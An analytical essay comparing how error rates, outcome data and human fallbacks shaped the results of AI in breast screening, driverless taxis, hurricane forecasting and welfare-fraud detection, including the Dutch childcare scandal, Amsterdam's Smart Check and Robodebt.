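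For every 10,000 women, clinics using the AI found 67 cancers and made 307 false recalls, compared with 57 cancers and 326 false recalls without it. The AI shows an alert only after the radiologist has reached a judgement, so it acts as a real second check. Across the whole study, these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the study had no follow-up to show how many of those women had cancer.

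These rates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing a viewer, and some read the tagged images with AI and the harder ones without it. The recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group before adjustment and 2.5% lower afterwards. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a placebo in place of the AI and found almost no difference in cancer detection, but the margin of error was more than ten percentage points either way. In situ cancers account for more than half of the extra diagnoses, which makes overdiagnosis a bigger worry here than in the Swedish trial.

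PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if the AI decided alone. The AI tagged 57% of the images as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those images, clinics would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. In the AI group, reading the tagged images led to 20 cancer diagnoses and 1,885 false recalls, or about 94 false recalls for each cancer. Leaving aside the cost of radiologists' time, a health service would have reason to keep reading them if it considers a missed cancer more than about 94 times as bad as a needless recall.

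Automation bias may also mean that the 20 cancers understate what the AI missed. In the control group, radiologists wrote their reports without the AI viewer, though some may have seen the tags beforehand. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 images that the AI classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance or to who chose which viewer, but automation bias would also produce it.

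A hospital elsewhere can't simply copy the settings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes running Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it influence any decisions. The team had to reset the threshold because the images differed too much from earlier ones. On stored mammograms, the same system had a sensitivity of 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. Both are lower than the Swedish figures, mainly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months and compared the AI with one reader rather than two. A hospital's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the hospital also states how long it waited for cancers to appear.

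Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI, according to Lund University. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that Britain is testing it further in a £10 million trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will still read each image, according to Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) for Xinhua. So even the largest new trial doesn't test whether the AI could clear women by itself.

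### Driverless taxis

Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can advise the car, but it does the driving, so people have delegated far more to it than to any mammography system. The natural comparison is with human drivers in the same places.

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. Waymo (2026) published figures in June for more than 220 million driverless miles, and an update followed in September. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) and *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) report the newer figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, made its own comparison, and *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the results.

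| Who made the comparison | Miles | Kind of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, July 2026 | about 50 million | Crashes of all severities studied | 68% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | over 220 million | Any reported injury | 82% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | over 220 million | Serious or fatal injury | 94% |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Any reported injury | 82% |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Serious crashes | 95% |

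The IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo says its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. That is an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and roughly 1,030 for human drivers.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, which even the independent study relies on. Its competitors don't, so nobody outside those firms can calculate their crash rates. A good record for Waymo is therefore no evidence about driverless cars in general, and a firm with a poor record has a reason to keep its mileage private.

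Waymo has driven enough miles to assess injuries but not deaths. By the testing formula, a company needs 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill no more often than the average American driver. Waymo has driven 271 million, a distance over which average drivers would have caused about three deaths, so even a perfect record would fall just short. Waymo counts injuries regardless of fault, and if we count deaths the same way, there has been at least one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a group of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo added some 50 million miles between its June and September reports, so it could reach 435 million within a year. The comparison would still be rough, because the national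 average includes country roads and motorways as well as city streets.

Averages also hide differences between places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin, Texas, as an exception to the IIHS result. More seriously, the human benchmark on Waymo's safety page covers surface streets but not freeways. In November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and banned them there. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

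The crash statistics and the regulator could both be right. Very few of the miles behind the 82% figure can have been in freeway construction zones, so a car could be dangerous there without much effect on the average. This is why Herd and colleagues want a separate count for each set of driving conditions. Stopping is also a weaker fallback on a freeway, because a car stopped in a lane of fast traffic creates a new danger.

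American recalls of self-driving cars have mostly dealt with false negatives. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because the software could drive into gates and chains, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 after some passed stopped school buses. Waymo carried out both recalls through software updates. In January 2026 the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

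False positives are needless braking and stopping, and nobody publishes a rate for them. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 because they could brake hard unexpectedly. NHTSA had begun investigating after motorcyclists ran into the back of two of them. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions. Waymo said the cars could cross junctions with dead lights but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Critics of abstention should expect this kind of failure, since the reviewers could handle a normal day's doubtful cases but not the thousands that arose together when conditions changed.

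Waymo's injury figures include part of the harm from false positives. They count every crash regardless of fault, so they include a crash in which a Waymo brakes needlessly and a driver who runs into it is hurt. The 82% reduction is therefore a net result for both kinds of error, measured in injuries. It leaves out delays, blocked junctions and any ambulance stuck behind a stationary taxi. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its technology "continues to outperform human benchmarks". That claim is well supported for injuries on city streets, but there is no human benchmark for needless stops.

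### Hurricane forecasts

A hurricane forecast that points to the wrong stretch of coast makes both errors at once, because some people get no warning and others evacuate unnecessarily. Dozens of people died while evacuating the Houston area before Hurricane Rita in 2005, and the storm then came ashore farther east.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. Conventional models use equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. DeepMind's is a neural network trained on past weather, and nobody can trace how it turns today's measurements into a forecast of next week's storm. It still needs the same measurements from satellites, aircraft and buoys as the conventional models.

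Forecasters measure track error, the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. Agence France-Presse (AFP), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), reported that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, compared the model with the center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

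Smaller track errors reduce false positives without increasing misses. Suppose the error in predicting where a storm will cross a straight coast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 km. To include the true landfall 95% of the time, officials have to prepare about 780 km of coast. If the error shrinks by 30%, they need to prepare only about 550 km for the same protection. The mammography systems also improved by telling cases apart better rather than by moving a threshold.

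One season provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The center issues a new forecast every six hours, but successive forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. By early September, only part of the season's storms had occurred, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking. The comparison is very hard to manipulate, however, because the center publishes its forecasts before anyone knows where the storm will go, and they can be checked against its actual path within days.

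Forecasters still make the final decision, even though the model outperformed the official forecast. They could see its predictions before issuing their own, and copying its tracks would have reduced their average error at five days. This looks similar to breast screening, where readers overruled correct advice.

There are still reasons to keep human forecasters. A warning has to cover flooding from the sea, rain, and the area of damaging wind as well as the storm's track. Forecasters also avoid large swings from one forecast to the next, because a city can't evacuate, return and evacuate again, though this caution makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate. A network trained on past storms might do badly on one unlike any of them, but forecasters can also consult the physical models, and they have a reason to look closer if the network's forecast differs sharply from all of those. The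 network's past performance supports giving it more weight in the official forecast, but we can't tell from it how the network would perform in the rare storm for which the forecasters are the fallback.

### Checks for welfare fraud

Governments also use learned systems to choose whose benefits to investigate. A false positive subjects an honest person to an intrusive inquiry and may delay money they need for food and rent. A false negative lets an incorrect payment continue, and the recipient may have to repay it.

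The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is the best-known failure. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score the risk that a new one was wrong. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told them why a score was high. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

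The model was not the only cause of the harm. Some of the best-known cases began when officials investigated whole childminding agencies, without any score from the model. The authority also applied the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the fees could lose the whole year's subsidy and end up owing tens of thousands of euros. Making the model more accurate or easier to understand would not have changed that policy.

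Amsterdam tried to build a better system, Smart Check, to help decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. A person would still investigate and decide. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation. The city used only 15 inputs, excluding nationality, gender and age. It also sought advice from outside experts and consulted a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the whole idea.

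It also chose a readable model for Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine, so officials could see exactly how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the score. Caruana and colleagues produced their pneumonia charts with an earlier version of this method.

An early version nevertheless flagged too many innocent people who weren't Dutch. The developers reweighted the training cases, which largely removed this bias in tests. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias went the other way, and the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and too many women. It also wasn't clearly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

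The pilot exposed the problem before the system became routine. People found the new bias by counting wrong flags in each group, not from the readable curves, and they could have done the same count with an opaque model.

The data posed a harder problem. Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. If they had been more suspicious of some applicants, the records would contain more confirmed problems among those applicants simply because caseworkers had investigated more of them. The records also contained nothing about problems among applicants whom nobody had investigated.

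Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications, and its caseworkers investigate 200 and find something wrong with 80. The city knows that 120 of the investigations were false positives, but not how many problems it missed among the other 800. If a new model flags different people, these records may wrongly make it look better or worse than the caseworkers.

What counts as a problem is also partly a matter of judgement. Doctors looking at a biopsy will usually agree whether it contains cancer, but officials may disagree about whether an applicant who failed to mention a small gift from a relative made an honest mistake, or whether the omission was worth investigating.

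### Whether opacity explains the failures

If opacity were the main cause of failure, the readable systems should have done better than the networks. The table also includes Robodebt, an Australian scheme from 2015 to 2019, because its method was about as readable as possible. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their average income over the year. A person who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so the scheme calculated a debt they didn't owe.

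| Use | Could people read the model? | When operators learn of false positives | When operators learn of misses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | No | Usually within weeks | Over two years or more | More cancers found, no clear rise in false recalls |
| Driverless taxis | No | Seldom, unless someone is hurt | At once, if the car crashes | Fewer injuries on city streets |
| Hurricane tracks | No | Within days | Within days | Smaller errors than the official forecast |
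| Smart Check | Yes | After an investigation | Almost never | No clear gain over caseworkers |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No | Often years later | Almost never | Tens of thousands of parents harmed |
| Robodebt | Yes | If the person managed to disprove the debt | Seldom | Government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts |

All three successes use opaque networks, and two of the three failures used methods that anyone could check. The first Epic sepsis model, a logistic regression, fits the same pattern because it did badly when outsiders tested it against a clinical definition of sepsis. COMPAS fits too. It predicts arrests rather than crimes, so its outcome data omit offences the police never learn of. Poor outcome data explains these results better than opacity does.

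However, six examples chosen because they are well known can't settle the matter. The successes also involve images, traffic and weather, where deep networks have large advantages over readable models. Predicting what a person will do is hard for any method, and better records might only have made it clearer that Smart Check didn't work.

In the successful cases, the completeness of the outcome data mattered more than its speed. Breast screening has slow feedback on misses, but the Swedish researchers waited two years and counted the interval cancers in both groups. Hurricane forecasters get feedback that is both fast and complete. Feedback on driverless cars is fast for crashes but almost absent for needless stops, which are the part of their performance we know least about.

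The number of comparable cases also matters. The Swedish trial could detect a difference in sensitivity of about seven percentage points because it screened more than 100,000 women in much the same way. Waymo has driven many miles on city streets but far fewer beside freeway roadworks, and its trouble in November 2026 came in conditions where it had the least driving experience.

Each success also had a measured human baseline. The Swedish researchers found that AI-supported readers missed about a fifth of cancers, which sounds alarming, but in the control group two radiologists missed about a quarter. Amsterdam also compared its model with its caseworkers, which is largely why it could tell that the model wasn't worth keeping. The Dutch tax authority had no comparable figure for how often its officials wrongly accused parents.

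A fallback limits the damage while people are still learning a system's error rates, but it offers little protection if it shares the system's mistake. A radiologist reads the mammogram, and forecasters can fall back on physical models. A parent who received a demand from the tax authority could appeal, but the authority and the courts upheld the strict repayment rule for years, so appeals often failed even when the demand was grossly unfair.

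Opacity made the childcare scandal worse. Officials can't check the reason for a high score if they don't know it, and parents can't dispute it if nobody tells them what it is. This matters much less in breast screening, because a recalled woman gets further tests that settle whether she has cancer, so nobody has to explain the AI's score. A readable model is therefore most valuable where the truth is hard to establish by other means, but that is also where it is hardest to show that the model works.

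The successes and failures also differ in their incentives, which have little to do with machine learning. A radiologist and a patient both want the right answer, and a forecaster gains nothing from a wrong forecast. In a fraud investigation, the government loses money when it misses fraud, but the applicant suffers when the accusation is false. An agency under pressure to recover money may not look hard for people it has wrongly accused. The Dutch and Australian governments both received complaints long before they stopped using their systems.

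To estimate how many problem applications it misses, a city could investigate a random sample of those it would otherwise have approved. In the example of 1,000 applications, suppose it investigated 100 of the 800 and found problems in five. It could then estimate that it had missed about 40, though the true number might be anywhere from about 13 to 90. But the city would investigate around 95 honest people only to improve the statistics. A comparable measurement in the Swedish trial placed little burden on the women, because the researchers mainly had to wait and see who became ill. Investigations would place a real burden on welfare applicants, and a city might reasonably decide that it has no right to impose it. It would then not know its miss rate, whether a person or a model chose whom to investigate.
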